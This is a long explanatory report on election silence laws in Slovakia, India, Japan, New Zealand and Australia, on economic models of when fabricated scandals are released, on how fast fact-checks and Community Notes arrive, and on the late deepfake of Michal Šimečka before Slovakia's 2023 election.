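# Election silence laws and time-limited rules on AI-made content before a vote

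## What election silence laws forbid, for how long and why

Election silence is a legal ban on campaigning for a set time before and during voting. Some countries call it a moratorium, a blackout, a cooling-off period or a day of reflection. Dozens of democracies have such a ban, but what it covers varies widely. In Slovakia, anyone who makes a speech for a candidate in a town square on the eve of the vote risks a fine. In Australia, the ban covers only election advertisements on television and radio.

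Legislators wrote most of these rules with rallies, posters and broadcasters in mind. Campaigns now also include synthetic media, meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Synthetic media is a much broader category than deepfakes. For example, a party that uses AI to dub its leader's real speech into another language has made synthetic media but not a deepfake. Statutes differ in which of this material they cover. *General Elections and bye-elections 2026*, an April 2026 press note from the Election Commission of India, requires parties to label any AI-made or AI-altered campaign material as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content", whether or not it could fool anyone.

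Traditional election silence laws do not single out synthetic media. Publishing a deepfake during the silence period breaks them only if it counts as campaigning, and the same is true of a genuine recording.

### One law taken apart: Slovakia

Slovakia's rules are in a single act, the parliament's law on election campaigns (Národná rada Slovenskej republiky, *Zákon o volebnej kampani*, 2014). The version in force in April 2022 shows that a silence law involves many separate decisions.

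The core ban applies to parties, coalitions and candidates, who may campaign only from the day the state publishes the call for the election until 48 hours before election day. The act defines a campaign as any activity, of a kind people usually pay for, in which they promote their work, aims and programme to win office. Activity against a rival also counts.

The act counts back from the day of the election, not from the hour the polls open, so the silence lasts well over 48 hours. The village of Štefanovce elected a mayor on Saturday 15 March 2025. In the later case before the Supreme Administrative Court of the Slovak Republic, the losing candidate said the campaign had ended at midnight on Wednesday 12 March. By that count, the silence covered all of Thursday and Friday, and Saturday until voting ended. However, TASR's *Campaign for General Election Now Over, Moratorium in Place*, a news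 agency report on the 2016 general election, gave 7 am on the Thursday as the start of the silence.

Once the campaign is over, an individual commits an offence by acting for or against a party or candidate in a publicly accessible place, in particular by speaking, putting up posters or handing out gifts. From 48 hours before election day until voting ends, newspapers, news agencies, broadcasters and on-demand video services may not publish information for or against anyone standing. The act exempts internet broadcasting from this media ban.

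Several bodies enforce Slovakia's election silence. The State Commission for Elections fines parties that campaign during the silence €30,000 to €300,000, and presidential candidates €5,000 to €50,000. The culture ministry fines publishers and news agencies €1,000 to €10,000. District offices fine individuals €300 to €30,000. An older version of the law, available in English as the National Council of the Slovak Republic's *Act on election campaign* (2014), capped fines for individuals at €1,000. The authorities must impose a fine within three years of learning of a breach and within five years of the breach itself. The act doesn't give any of them the power to have material taken down while people are still voting.

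The act also does not distinguish true statements from false ones, or attacks from replies. A newspaper that prints a candidate's denial on the Friday is publishing information in that candidate's favour, and there is no exception for corrections. It is less clear whether the act forbids a bare denial on the candidate's own page, because "that recording is fake" does not promote a programme.

The reference to payment has caused the most trouble online. In paid promotion, a party buys an advertisement or pays a platform to show a post to people who do not follow the account. An organic post spreads without payment, through followers, shares and the platform's own ranking. It is unclear whether an organic post counts as an activity that people usually pay for. International IDEA's *Do any other restrictions on online media advertisement (beyond limits) exist?* reports that election observers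 from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe thought in 2019 that Slovak law did not regulate online campaigning, apart from opinion polls.

The Štefanovce case had the opposite outcome. The winning candidate, who won by a single vote, had sent voters text messages and Facebook Messenger messages during the silence, asking for support and inviting them to a light snack. According to the Supreme Administrative Court of the Slovak Republic's summary, *SMS messages and social media messages addressed to voters*, the judges held in June 2025 that payment is only an indication. They looked instead at a message's purpose and content, whether it reached voters, and whether it can be attributed to a party or candidate. They found that the messages broke the silence but let the result stand because the messages were too general to have changed even one vote.

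The attribution part of the test works for a candidate who texts the neighbours, but it works poorly for an anonymous deepfake, because nobody can tie the clip to a party. For the deepfake, a prosecutor would have to use the offence for individuals and argue that a social media feed is a "publicly accessible place".

### How other countries draw the ban

Slovakia is among the countries that ban nearly all campaigning for one to three days. Argentina bans it for two days before the vote and Indonesia for three. India's 48-hour ban ends when the polls close, so it includes the voting itself. For the 2026 assembly election in Assam, Lokmat Times' *ECI bans all campaigning, opinion polls, and voter outreach* (2026) reported a start at 5 pm on 7 April, two days before polls closed. Two 48-hour bans can therefore start most of a day apart, depending on whether they include voting hours.

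India's law, as set out in Indian Kanoon's *Section 126(1) in The Representation of the People Act, 1951* (1951), binds everyone ("No person shall") but forbids only certain ways of reaching the public: meetings and processions, election matter shown by "cinematograph, television or other similar apparatus", and concerts, plays or other entertainments that draw a crowd. The list omits newspapers, and social media did not exist when it was written. The Election Commission of India nevertheless says print and social media must comply. "Similar apparatus" could plausibly cover a phone screen, but it is harder to see how it covers a newspaper.

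Japan and New Zealand confine the ban to polling day. Japanese law lets people campaign until the day before the vote, and Ibaraki Prefecture's *選挙運動の規制について*, a leaflet on the campaign rules, applies the same limit to the internet. Among the few exceptions, a party may leave posters on the official boards and keep a campaign office open at least 300 metres from the polling place entrance, according to Takanezawa Town's *選挙運動 できること・できないこと*, a list of what campaigners may and may not do. A leaflet that Tochigi City issued around a 2013 reform puts the penalty for campaigning outside the permitted period at up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000, with suspension of the right to vote and to stand. It also gives the definition of campaigning that Japanese courts use, which is an act that directly or indirectly helps to win votes for the purpose of getting a particular candidate elected.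 Read literally, this doesn't cover a late attack that damages someone without recommending anyone else, whereas the Slovak definition includes activity against a rival.

New Zealand's full ban on campaigning lasts only until 7 pm on election day, but it covers ordinary social media users as well as campaigners. At the 2026 general election, people could vote in advance from 26 October to 6 November, and campaigning could continue during that period except inside voting places and within 10 metres of their entrances. On election day, 7 November, it was banned everywhere until 7 pm, according to the Electoral Commission's *2026 Rules once voting starts* (2026). New Zealand normally exempts personal political views shared online from its advertising rules, but the Electoral Commission's *Rules once voting starts Port Waikato By election* warns that this exemption lapses on election day, so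 even a profile picture could break the law. Voters may post that they have voted, but not for whom or why, and 1News' *Why you can't tell social media who you're voting for today* (2023) put the possible fine at NZ$20,000. The ban therefore applies to a deepfake that an ordinary user posts, whether or not anyone paid for it or the user has ties to a party.

Australia's ban is among the longest and also one of the narrowest. It runs from the end of the Wednesday before the vote until polls close on the Saturday, which in May 2025 meant 66 hours. It covers only election advertisements on television and radio, according to *Election and referendum blackout periods*, guidance from ACMA, the country's media regulator. Print and online services are exempt, including anything a viewer streams on a smart television. The rule is a condition of the broadcaster's licence, so enforcing it does not require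 a criminal court, but enforcement can still be slow. Prime Television Victoria ran 23 election advertisements on the Thursday before the 2025 vote. ACMA announced the breach in October, five months after the election, and was still considering what action to take (*Prime TV Victoria breaches election blackout rules*, 2025).

Britain and the United States restrict campaigning even less. British broadcasters must stop discussing election issues while polling stations are open, but parties can canvass all day, and newspapers and websites can publish as usual. American states may keep campaigners out of a small zone around the polling place, but the Supreme Court's reading of free speech leaves little room for a wider ban.

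| Country | When the ban runs | Whom it binds and what it stops | What stays lawful | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | Two full days before polling day, then until voting ends | Parties, candidates, businesses and individuals: campaigning. Press and broadcasters: information for or against anyone standing | Internet broadcasting, as far as the media ban goes | Národná rada Slovenskej republiky |
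| India | 48 hours, ending when the poll closes | Everyone: meetings, processions, election matter on screens, entertainments | On the statute's wording, whatever is not on that list | Indian Kanoon |
| Japan | Polling day | Everyone: acts to get a candidate elected | Posters already on official boards; campaign offices 300 metres or more away | Takanezawa Town |
| New Zealand | Election day until 7 pm | Everyone: advertising and anything that influences voters, online included | Reminders to vote | Electoral Commission, 1News |
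| Australia | End of Wednesday until polls close on Saturday | Broadcasters: election advertisements | Online and print advertising | ACMA |

### Bans on publishing polls

Many countries also forbid publishing opinion polls shortly before a vote. This rule is separate from the campaign ban, though news reports often conflate the two. A campaign ban stops persuasion, while a poll ban stops factual reports of how other people mean to vote, and the two can differ in length. In Slovakia, the campaign silence was 48 hours in both 2016 and 2022, but the poll ban was two weeks in 2016, as TASR reported, and 48 hours in 2022.

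A Slovak business that campaigns during the silence is fined between €3,000 and €100,000, depending on how serious the breach was, while one that publishes a poll is fined a flat €100,000. Under a separate rule for exit polls, pollsters may ask people leaving the polling station how they voted, but nobody may publish the answers until voting ends. India also has separate rules for opinion polls and exit polls. According to News On AIR's *Election Commission issues advisory for media on silence period and exit polls*, broadcasters may not show opinion polls during the 48-hour silence, and exit polls come under a further ban that extends to print.

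### The reasons for silence

Officials most often justify these laws as a way to keep the vote calm. New Zealand's law is meant to "leave voters alone" on the day so that they can vote without interference, according to the Electoral Commission's *No campaigning on election day* (2005). Before the Bihar election, Greater Kashmir (2025) reported that India's Election Commission spoke of a calm environment for informed decisions. A day of reflection is also meant to give voters time to weigh what they have already heard. Neither reason has much to do with lies. A truthful leaflet disturbs the calm as much as a false one, which is why the laws don't distinguish between them.

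Such a broad ban is probably also unnecessary for keeping the vote calm. *A trying operation under the influence of chloroform*, a Pundit commentary on the New Zealand rule, points out that pressuring voters is already a crime there, punishable by up to two years in prison, and asks how a party sign on somebody's lawn threatens the integrity of the vote.

Japanese authorities put more weight on equality between candidates. Takizawa City's *選挙運動*, a leaflet for residents, warns that without limits on campaigning, a candidate's wealth could distort the result. This is a reason for campaign limits in general, including a fixed end date. It applies well to sound trucks and television time, where the richer side could otherwise outspend its opponents on the last evening. It applies less well to deepfakes, which cost little to make and which strangers may spread for free.

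Of the usual reasons for election silence, only the principle that nobody should have a last word the other side cannot answer bears directly on late falsehoods. The Supreme Administrative Court of the Slovak Republic came close to making this the test of a serious breach. It let the Štefanovce result stand because the messages contained no sudden new information that the opponent had no chance to answer. A convincing fake on the Friday would be such information. But the silence protects the opponent only if the attacker obeys it. If the attacker does not, the same ban still applies to an opponent who wants to reply through a newspaper or a broadcast.

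All these reasons also assume that people vote at the end of the silence, and fewer now do. Free TV, the lobby for Australia's commercial broadcasters, said in 2025 that close to half of Australians would have voted by election day, many after seeing political advertisements. Its chief executive calls the blackout "a relic of the 1980s" in B&T's *Free TV blasts election media blackout as outdated, illogical*. The lobby wants the advertising revenue back, but its point about early voting holds. Australian polling centres opened on 22 April 2025 and the blackout began on 1 May, so anyone who voted in the first nine days voted during ordinary campaigning.

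## Why the timing of a false claim matters

Reporters and opponents have a month to check a false claim that comes out a month before an election, but if it comes out the evening before, they have only a few hours, and many people will vote without seeing an answer. A voter's rebuttal time is the time between a claim's release and the moment that voter casts a ballot. A late attack is damaging content released so close to the vote that there is little time to check or answer it.

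A sensational recording that appears hours before the polls open looks suspicious to voters partly because of its timing, so waiting until the last evening is not always the best strategy for someone with a fake.

### Credibility against scrutiny

The economists Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018), in *When to Drop a Bombshell*, modelled this choice as a game between two players. The sender is an opposition politician or organisation that wants to damage a candidate. The voter has to make a decision on a fixed date. The game runs like this:

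1. The voter starts with some belief, a probability between 0 and 1, that the candidate is unfit for office.
2. At a random moment the sender gets hold of scandalous material. Nobody else sees this happen. The sender knows whether the material is authentic, so that scrutiny would tend to confirm it, or fake, so that scrutiny would tend to clear the candidate.
3. The sender releases the material at once, waits, or never releases it.
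4. On release, the voter forms a first opinion from the timing alone. Public scrutiny then begins, and the voter learns more the longer it lasts.
5. On election day the sender's payoff is the voter's final belief that the candidate is unfit.

Any sender benefits when people believe the material more at first, but scrutiny helps only a sender whose material is authentic, because each extra day of checking makes a fake less believable on average.

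Behaviour is stable only when voters trust late claims less than early ones, by just enough that someone with a fake gains nothing by changing its release date. If voters believed early and late claims equally, anyone with a fake would hold it back as long as possible, so all the early claims would be authentic. Voters would then come to believe early claims completely, and someone with a fake would gain by releasing it early.

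In the resulting equilibrium, the sender releases authentic material as soon as it arrives. Fakes tend to come out later, and some never come out. Fakes tend to come later in every equilibrium of the game, but authentic material is not always released immediately. In some equilibria, the sender releases nothing on certain dates for fear that voters would assume anything released then was fake. Gratton and colleagues rule these equilibria out in the October 2017 text of the paper, using a standard refinement from game theory.

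Voters discount late claims but don't dismiss them, because real material also surfaces late. A month before the 2016 US presidential election, the Washington Post released a video of Donald Trump talking disparagingly about women, and said it had obtained the unedited footage only hours earlier. In the model, a release at any time before the deadline at first makes the voter think worse of the candidate than no release would.

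When fakes take longer to debunk, senders are more likely to release them and start doing so earlier in the campaign. A rule that hinders fact-checking in the last days before a vote could therefore make each fake more effective and encourage more of them.

The 2016 draft of the paper gives an example of the choice of when to release a claim. On 8 September 2004, CBS broadcast a story based on documents that seemed to show George W. Bush disobeying orders during his time in the Air National Guard. On 20 September, twelve days later and six weeks before the election, CBS reported that its source had lied. If the documents had appeared in the last week of October, they might well have gone unexposed until after the vote, but voters would also have had more reason to doubt them.

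### What the record of presidential scandals shows

Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on a list of scandals compiled by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan. They studied the first terms of the five US presidents from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush, all of whom ran for re-election, and dated each scandal by its first mention in the Washington Post. They classed a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed wrongdoing or other damaging conduct, and as fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone linked to it was eventually cleared.

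Most of the fake scandals broke in the last three months before the election, while the real ones were spread across the whole term. However, there were only 15 scandals. A test of whether the fakes came later gave a p-value of 0.114 for the full term, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.003 for the ten scandals in the last 60 weeks.

This is decent evidence that weak allegations cluster before elections, though it rests on only 15 scandals, and a scandal that ends in acquittal was not necessarily fabricated. The evidence also concerns timing over weeks and months, and there are too few cases to tell whether the same pattern holds within the last 48 hours.

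### A worked example

This example uses hypothetical numbers and the simplest version of the model, in which checkers can expose a fake at any moment but never wrongly expose an authentic claim as fake. Let m, the voter's belief in the claim on release, be 0.5. Suppose checkers expose fakes at a rate of 1/24 per hour, so that the average fake takes a day to be exposed.

The chance that a fake survives for t hours is e^(-t/24). If checkers expose it, belief falls to zero. If it survives, the voter grows more confident, because checkers would probably have caught a fake by then, and belief rises to m / (m + (1-m)e^(-t/24)). Multiplying the two gives the average belief left to a fake on polling day:

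e^(-t/24) × m / (m + (1-m)e^(-t/24))

| Rebuttal time | Average belief left to a fake if m = 0.5 | Value of m at which the fake does no better than at 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 12 hours | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 hours | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 48 hours | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 72 hours | 0.05 | Even m = 1 leaves it worse off |

With m fixed at 0.5, releasing the fake 12 hours before the vote instead of 48 triples its effect. If fakes are exposed at half the usual rate, one released 48 hours before the vote has the same effect as one released 24 hours before under normal checking, and the average belief rises from 0.12 to 0.27. A law that slows debunking, for example by stopping newspapers from printing a denial, therefore has the same effect as leaving less time to check the fake. The figure of 0.27 also assumes that voters know checking has slowed down. If they interpret two days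 without a denial as they would under normal checking, the average is 0.32.

The last column adds suspicion. A fake released 12 hours before the vote loses its advantage over one released at 48 hours only if voters' initial belief, m, falls from 0.5 to 0.13. If m falls only to 0.3, the 12-hour fake still ends up at 0.25, about twice what it would get at 48 hours. A fake released more than about 51 hours before the vote has less than a 12% chance of surviving, so even complete initial trust couldn't make up for the extra scrutiny.

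Voters who protect themselves against late fakes with this much suspicion will ignore most true late news as well. Belief in an authentic claim that emerges 12 hours before the vote also starts at 0.13, and it rises only to 0.20 by polling day. If the claim emerged 48 hours before the vote and belief started at 0.5, it would reach 0.88.

Gratton and colleagues suggest that their model could help evaluate pre-election blackouts, which they say exist in more than a third of countries, but they do not attempt this. The worked example gives a rough idea of a blackout's effect, which depends on who complies. If everyone obeyed a 48-hour silence, every claim would leave at least 48 hours for rebuttal, and a fake would get at most 0.12. If an anonymous attacker ignores the silence while newspapers and the target obey it, and this halves the speed of checking, a fake released with 12 hours left gets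 0.44 instead of 0.38.

### Why the best moment may not be the last day

Brody (2019), in *Modelling election dynamics and the impact of disinformation*, arrived at a much earlier release date for a fake. In this model, voters keep updating their preference between two candidates as they receive information, which is a steady signal mixed with random noise. A fake adds a bias in one direction that voters don't know about.

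In Brody's example of a one-year campaign, the candidate who would benefit from a fake has 49.5% support and a 47.3% chance of winning. A fake released at the best time raises that chance to 52.8%. The best time is four-fifths of the way through the campaign, or about 73 days before the vote.

In Brody's model, a fake is strongest on polling day if it is released well before the last day, because it starts with no strength and needs time to build. Meanwhile, suppression weakens it. If h is the time between release and the vote, the fake's strength on polling day is proportional to h × e^(-αh), where α is the rate of suppression. This is zero when h is zero and highest when h equals 1/α. Brody set α at 5 per year, so the fake is strongest on polling day if it is released a fifth of a year before the vote.

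The four-fifths figure therefore depends on the chosen α, and Brody describes the parameters as arbitrary. If suppression takes about a day instead of ten weeks, the same formula puts the best release time one day before the vote, although the fake would then have to build strength much faster to have the same effect. Online content does spread on roughly that timescale. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites an average half-life of 6.25 hours for reposts on X, which means a typical post gets half its reposts in about that time.

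The two models disagree less than their main results suggest, because they start from different assumptions. Gratton and colleagues assume that everyone hears a claim at once, which favours waiting. Brody assumes that a claim has to spread but that nobody becomes suspicious of it. An attacker who considered both spread and suspicion would want to release a fake early enough for it to reach people, but too late for a rebuttal to reach them. For a clip on social media, that could easily mean the last day or two before the vote.

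### What the models leave out

In the version of the Gratton model behind the worked example, exposing a fake makes the voter certain that the candidate is fit for office. This is a large part of why some senders don't release one. But when people learn that an anonymous clip is a deepfake, they may return to what they thought before. Its maker would then have lost little by trying, and most of the deterrent would disappear.

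To give late claims less weight, voters also need to know when a claim first came out. Someone who gets a clip from a cousin on a messaging app may not know whether it is an hour or a month old.

Each model also has only one deadline, and in the Gratton model all voters learn the results of scrutiny at once. Real voters have different deadlines, particularly where many vote early, and many people who see a false claim will never see the correction. The worked example also omits the case of a politician who calls a genuine recording a deepfake, which may also be impossible to refute in time if only a day remains before the vote.

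### How fast corrections arrive

Both models assume a speed of correction, which researchers have measured. Professional fact-checkers are slow compared with the length of a silence period. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 rumours on Twitter, now X, around the 2022 US midterm elections. Fact-checkers covered 47% of them, and only 37% of those that started before the election. When they covered a rumour, the median first fact-check came four days after it appeared, when 79% of the posts about it were already out. Even then, posts linking to fact-checks made up only 1.2% of the conversation.

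Those rumours were mainly about the voting process, and fact-checkers might well respond faster to a fake recording of a party leader. Still, four days is longer than the silence period in Slovakia, India or Australia.

Crowd-written corrections are quicker. Under the Community Notes system on X, users write short notes on misleading posts and other users rate them. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. The mean is much longer, at 65.7 hours, because some notes arrive very late. Arora and colleagues cite a newer median of 18.1 hours, and Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites an average of 26 hours. The one-day average in the worked example is therefore reasonable for a post that gets a note. Much of the audience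 has already seen the post by then. According to the review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by a post's half-life.

Most posts on X never get a note. Laprevotte examined 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 and found that X had published about one in ten. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% carried a displayed note. Many of the others needed no correction, since Grok rated as true about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, but many false posts still had no note.

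Gaps in fact-checking coverage matter as much as delay. Suppose that in the worked example checkers never get to half of all fakes, roughly the share of rumours that went unchecked in 2022, and expose the rest at the original rate. After 48 hours, the average remaining belief in a fake is 0.36 instead of 0.12, and it never falls below 0.33, however much time passes, so a longer silence period does little about fakes that nobody checks.

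AI has sped up part of the process. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their AI writer produced 52% of the notes on display in June 2026. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the AI proposed its note first 60% of the time. But the AI often starts late, because it finds posts through signals from users. The median post was three hours old when it entered the broadest feed that AI writers draw on, and ten hours old when it entered the narrowest.

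People still have to rate the notes, and a note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it. *Better with Experience* (2026) reports that health posts waited a median of six to seven hours for someone to write a note, then about as long again for raters to reach a verdict, so even writing notes instantly would remove only about half of the wait. Laprevotte tried to shorten the rating stage with a different rule for publishing notes. For notes that both rules would publish, the new rule saved a median of 0.9 hours, although it saved much more in the slowest cases.

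Repeat uploads of a fake are easier to correct. X can show a note about one image or video on other posts with matching media, as Arora and colleagues describe, so later copies can carry a correction from the start. This doesn't help in the first hours, before anyone has written and rated a note.

Grok typically answers within seconds. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which the answers of an earlier version, Grok-3, matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. But these answers often reach few people because they appear as replies to whoever asked. They are much more useful to a voter who already doubts a clip than to one who believes it and scrolls on.

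A new deepfake is also a hard case for AI-written notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and published 1,614 notes. Raters preferred these to human-written notes overall, but the advantage was small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker think their writer does best where authoritative sources already exist. For a new recording released the night before an election, the only source may be the candidate's denial.

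## What happened when a fake or a leak arrived in the final days

Slovakia elected a new parliament on Saturday 30 September 2023. On the Thursday before the vote, with the election silence already in force, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The conversation never took place. Šimečka's party came second, but there is only weak evidence for the claim, since made by many commentators, that this was the first election decided by a deepfake. The case is more useful for showing how a silence law works during a late attack, because journalists have reconstructed that Thursday almost minute by minute.

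### Slovakia, hour by hour

The clip lasts 2 minutes 13 seconds and shows still photographs of the two supposed speakers, with subtitles and poor-quality sound. In a transcript translated by the International Press Institute, a press freedom organisation, the fake Šimečka talks about votes from Roma settlements and about paying Tódová in a way that nobody could call a bribe. In a second fake, he seemed to promise a higher tax on beer.

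Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced the first clip to the public Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views. Harabin had forwarded it from a private account called "Gabika Ha", and no earlier source is known. Three hours later Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted the clip on Facebook, where it reached its largest audience.

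In the timeline below, the start of the silence comes from Bednárik's *Moratorium begins today at midnight*, a Slovak public radio report from the day before. The Friday entry comes from Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023), and the other times come from the International Press Institute. Polls opened at 7 am on the Saturday.

| Hours before polls opened | Local time | Event |
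|---|---|---|
| 55 | Thursday, midnight | The election silence begins |
| 45 | 10:04 am | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 43 | 12:05 pm | Harabin posts the clip on Telegram |
| 40 | 3:05 pm | Marček posts it on Facebook |
| 39 | 3:58 pm | Denník N says the clip is a hoax |
| 38 | 4:41 pm | The police warn of manipulated recordings connected with the election |
| 33 | 9:51 pm | The news agency AFP publishes a detailed fact-check |
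| 32 | 10:47 pm | Denník N publishes a longer denial, with a statement from the interior ministry |
| 13 | Friday, 5:31 pm | Bloomberg describes the clip and names Šimečka |

The silence lasted nearly 71 hours, until voting ended at 10:45 pm on the Saturday. TASR's *Election Moratorium Extended Again, until 10.45 p.m* (2023) explains that one polling station had stayed open late after a voter collapsed and died.

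On the same Thursday, Sergei Naryshkin, head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, accused the United States of trying to secure a win for Progressive Slovakia. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti published his statement at 11:43 am Moscow time, or 10:43 am in Bratislava. The clip's story was similar, and its file already existed by then. Daniel Milo, who headed the interior ministry's centre for combating hybrid threats, saw the resemblance but said nobody could prove a connection.

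Denník N called the clip a hoax 53 minutes after Marček's post. AFP published its full check less than ten hours after the clip first appeared on Telegram, compared with a median of four days for rumours around the 2022 US midterms. AFP was this fast partly through luck, because the tip came from its own expert contacts. Meta, which pays AFP to check posts on Facebook, had not flagged the clip.

Everyone who voted at a polling station therefore did so at least 33 hours after AFP published. ODIHR (2023), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, noted before the vote that postal votes from abroad had to reach the ministry by noon on the Friday. Most of those voters had therefore probably posted their ballots before the clip existed. Slovaks had more time to hear a rebuttal than the case's reputation suggests, but nobody measured how many of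 the people who heard the clip also heard that it was fake.

### What Slovak law let people say

Accounts of the case often say that the election silence stopped Slovaks from responding to the deepfake. The International Press Institute writes that the media could not report on the election and politicians could not comment publicly. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) goes further, saying that neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the deepfake.

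The law was narrower than that. In the April 2022 text from the Národná rada Slovenskej republiky, the media ban forbids only information for or against anyone standing, and it exempts internet broadcasting. (A newer version replaced this text at the end of May 2022, so details may have differed by the election.)

Šimečka himself had the most freedom to reply. Bednárik announced that unpaid social media posts by parties and candidates did not count as campaigning, and ODIHR described the rule the same way in its report on the 2024 presidential election. Šimečka called the recording "colossal, blatant stupidity". *Digital propaganda revolution dominates Slovak election campaign* (Sybera, 2023) reports that he released a Facebook video of himself after the recording came out. Since the Štefanovce ruling of 2025, a candidate in the same position would have to be more careful, because an unpaid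 post that denies a fake and then asks for votes could break the silence.

Denník N was in a less certain position. The ban does not mention news websites, but a court might treat a newspaper's site as part of a periodical. The paper could also respond without defending a candidate, because one of the two victims was not standing for election. Its editor, Matúš Kostolný, wrote that the deepfake "speaks in the voice of my colleague Monika Tódová in made-up sentences". Defending its own reporter in those words is not obviously publishing information in favour of anyone on the ballot.

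The restriction did apply to broadcasters, printed newspapers and news agencies. A bulletin reporting that someone had faked Šimečka's voice would probably have counted as information in his favour. Television was the most popular source of political information in Slovakia, according to ODIHR's 2023 report, so the law discouraged a correction where most voters would have seen it.

It is less clear that the lack of a televised debunking hurt Šimečka. Most Slovaks had probably never heard the clip, and debunking it on the evening news would have introduced it to many of them. The same ban also kept domestic broadcasters from airing the accusation. If the clip had already reached most of the country, the lack of a debunking on television would have been much more serious.

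The police warning is the hardest part to blame on the law. In The Dial's translation, the police told people only to "be advised of fake videos and recordings generated using artificial intelligence". They did not name Šimečka or identify the clip, so someone who had just heard the recording could not tell that the police meant that one. The Dial attributes the vagueness to the election silence, but the media ban does not mention police forces or ministries, and the offence for individuals concerns activity for or against a party or candidate. Officials may have read the law broadly, or may not have wanted to seem to take sides two days before a vote. The interior ministry did comment on the clip, in Denník N, by 10:47 that night.

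Foreign media faced no practical restriction. Bloomberg described the clip in English on the Friday afternoon. That evening the Russian state channel Rossiya 1 broadcast an interview in which Harabin said there were many signs that the election was rigged.

### What the platforms did

Slovakia's media regulator, the Council for Media Services, independently concluded that the recording was fake and asked Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok to block or label it. The Dial reports that TikTok acted first and that Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening. Telegram left the clip up.

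Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only faked video, in which someone appears to say words they never said, according to a Wired passage reproduced in Schneier's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*. The Slovak clip was technically a video file, but the faked part was the sound, which limited Meta's grounds for removing it under that policy. AFP still rated posts as false, which put a label and a link to the fact-check on them.

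Marček's post shows the difference between the two measures. Facebook labelled it on the Thursday, but it was still on his profile when Kőváry Sólymos published in November. By then, his posts of the clip had drawn about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. Nobody has published how many of those views came before the label.

Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told the International Press Institute that "the damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days." The platforms that responded to this clip did so within hours. Hargaš also complained that a video blocked on one platform keeps spreading on others, which fits the record better. By 4 pm on the Thursday, the clip was already on TikTok and in chain emails, and platforms could not label the emails.

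### Whether the recording swung the result

Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, won with almost 23% of the vote, and Progressive Slovakia got just under 18%. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) reject the idea that the recording explains this result. They point out that the result seemed an upset largely because exit polls had put Šimečka ahead, and that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

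Exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so if the clip had turned people away from Šimečka, the polls would already have included that effect. The gap between the exit polls and the count therefore reflects polling error, not the effect of the clip.

Fico's win was not a surprise either. Sybera called Smer the "poll-leading" party in an article published on election day. The Rossiya 1 report, though not neutral, also forecast 18 to 25% for Smer and 15 to 20% for its rival, and both results fell within those ranges.

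The known audience was also small. AFP's fact-checker Robert Barca estimated that the clip had more than 100,000 views on Facebook and another 30,000 from one Instagram post, and Harabin's Telegram post had about 13,000. Slovakia had 4.4 million registered voters, so these roughly 143,000 views would have reached about 3% of them if each view came from a different voter.

About three million people voted, so a lead of five percentage points was around 150,000 votes. To create that lead, the clip would have had to move about 75,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, more than one for every two recorded views. If it only persuaded Šimečka's supporters to stay at home, it would have had to persuade about 150,000 of them, more than the number of recorded views.

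This calculation leaves out the part of the audience that nobody could count. Kőváry Sólymos found only 47 posts from the last week of September that mentioned Tódová or a wiretap on public Facebook pages, groups and verified profiles, and only 20 of those were about the fake. The clip spread mostly through personal accounts, which the monitoring tool did not cover, and the count also excludes private messages and chain emails. The true audience was certainly larger, but it would have to be many times larger, and unusually easy to persuade, for the clip to account for a five-point lead.

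A smaller effect is possible. Slovakia divides seats proportionally among parties that win more than 5% of the vote, so even a slight shift can matter to a small party near that threshold. Nobody has shown such a shift, and the ban on publishing polls over the same days made one harder to detect.

De Nadal and Jančárik explain Fico's victory through longer-term causes, including years of pro-Russian disinformation, fatigue with the war in Ukraine and very low trust in institutions. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election. Their article is a commentary and doesn't measure the clip's effect either. Long-term causes can explain Fico's popularity even if there was also a late change of a point or so.

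The low trust probably limited how many votes the clip could change. In a survey that Kőváry Sólymos cites, 54% of voters feared election fraud, and Smer and other parties had campaigned on the subject. The people most ready to believe the recording therefore probably already opposed Šimečka. It might have done more harm if he had won, because his opponents could have used it as apparent proof that the election was stolen.

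### What happened to those who spread it

The election silence did not deter the clip's maker, who created the file ten hours into it. A fine is little threat to someone posting from an anonymous account. Harabin and Marček posted under their own names, but ODIHR's 2023 report found that Slovak authorities usually reviewed complaints about campaigning only after an election, with no set deadline.

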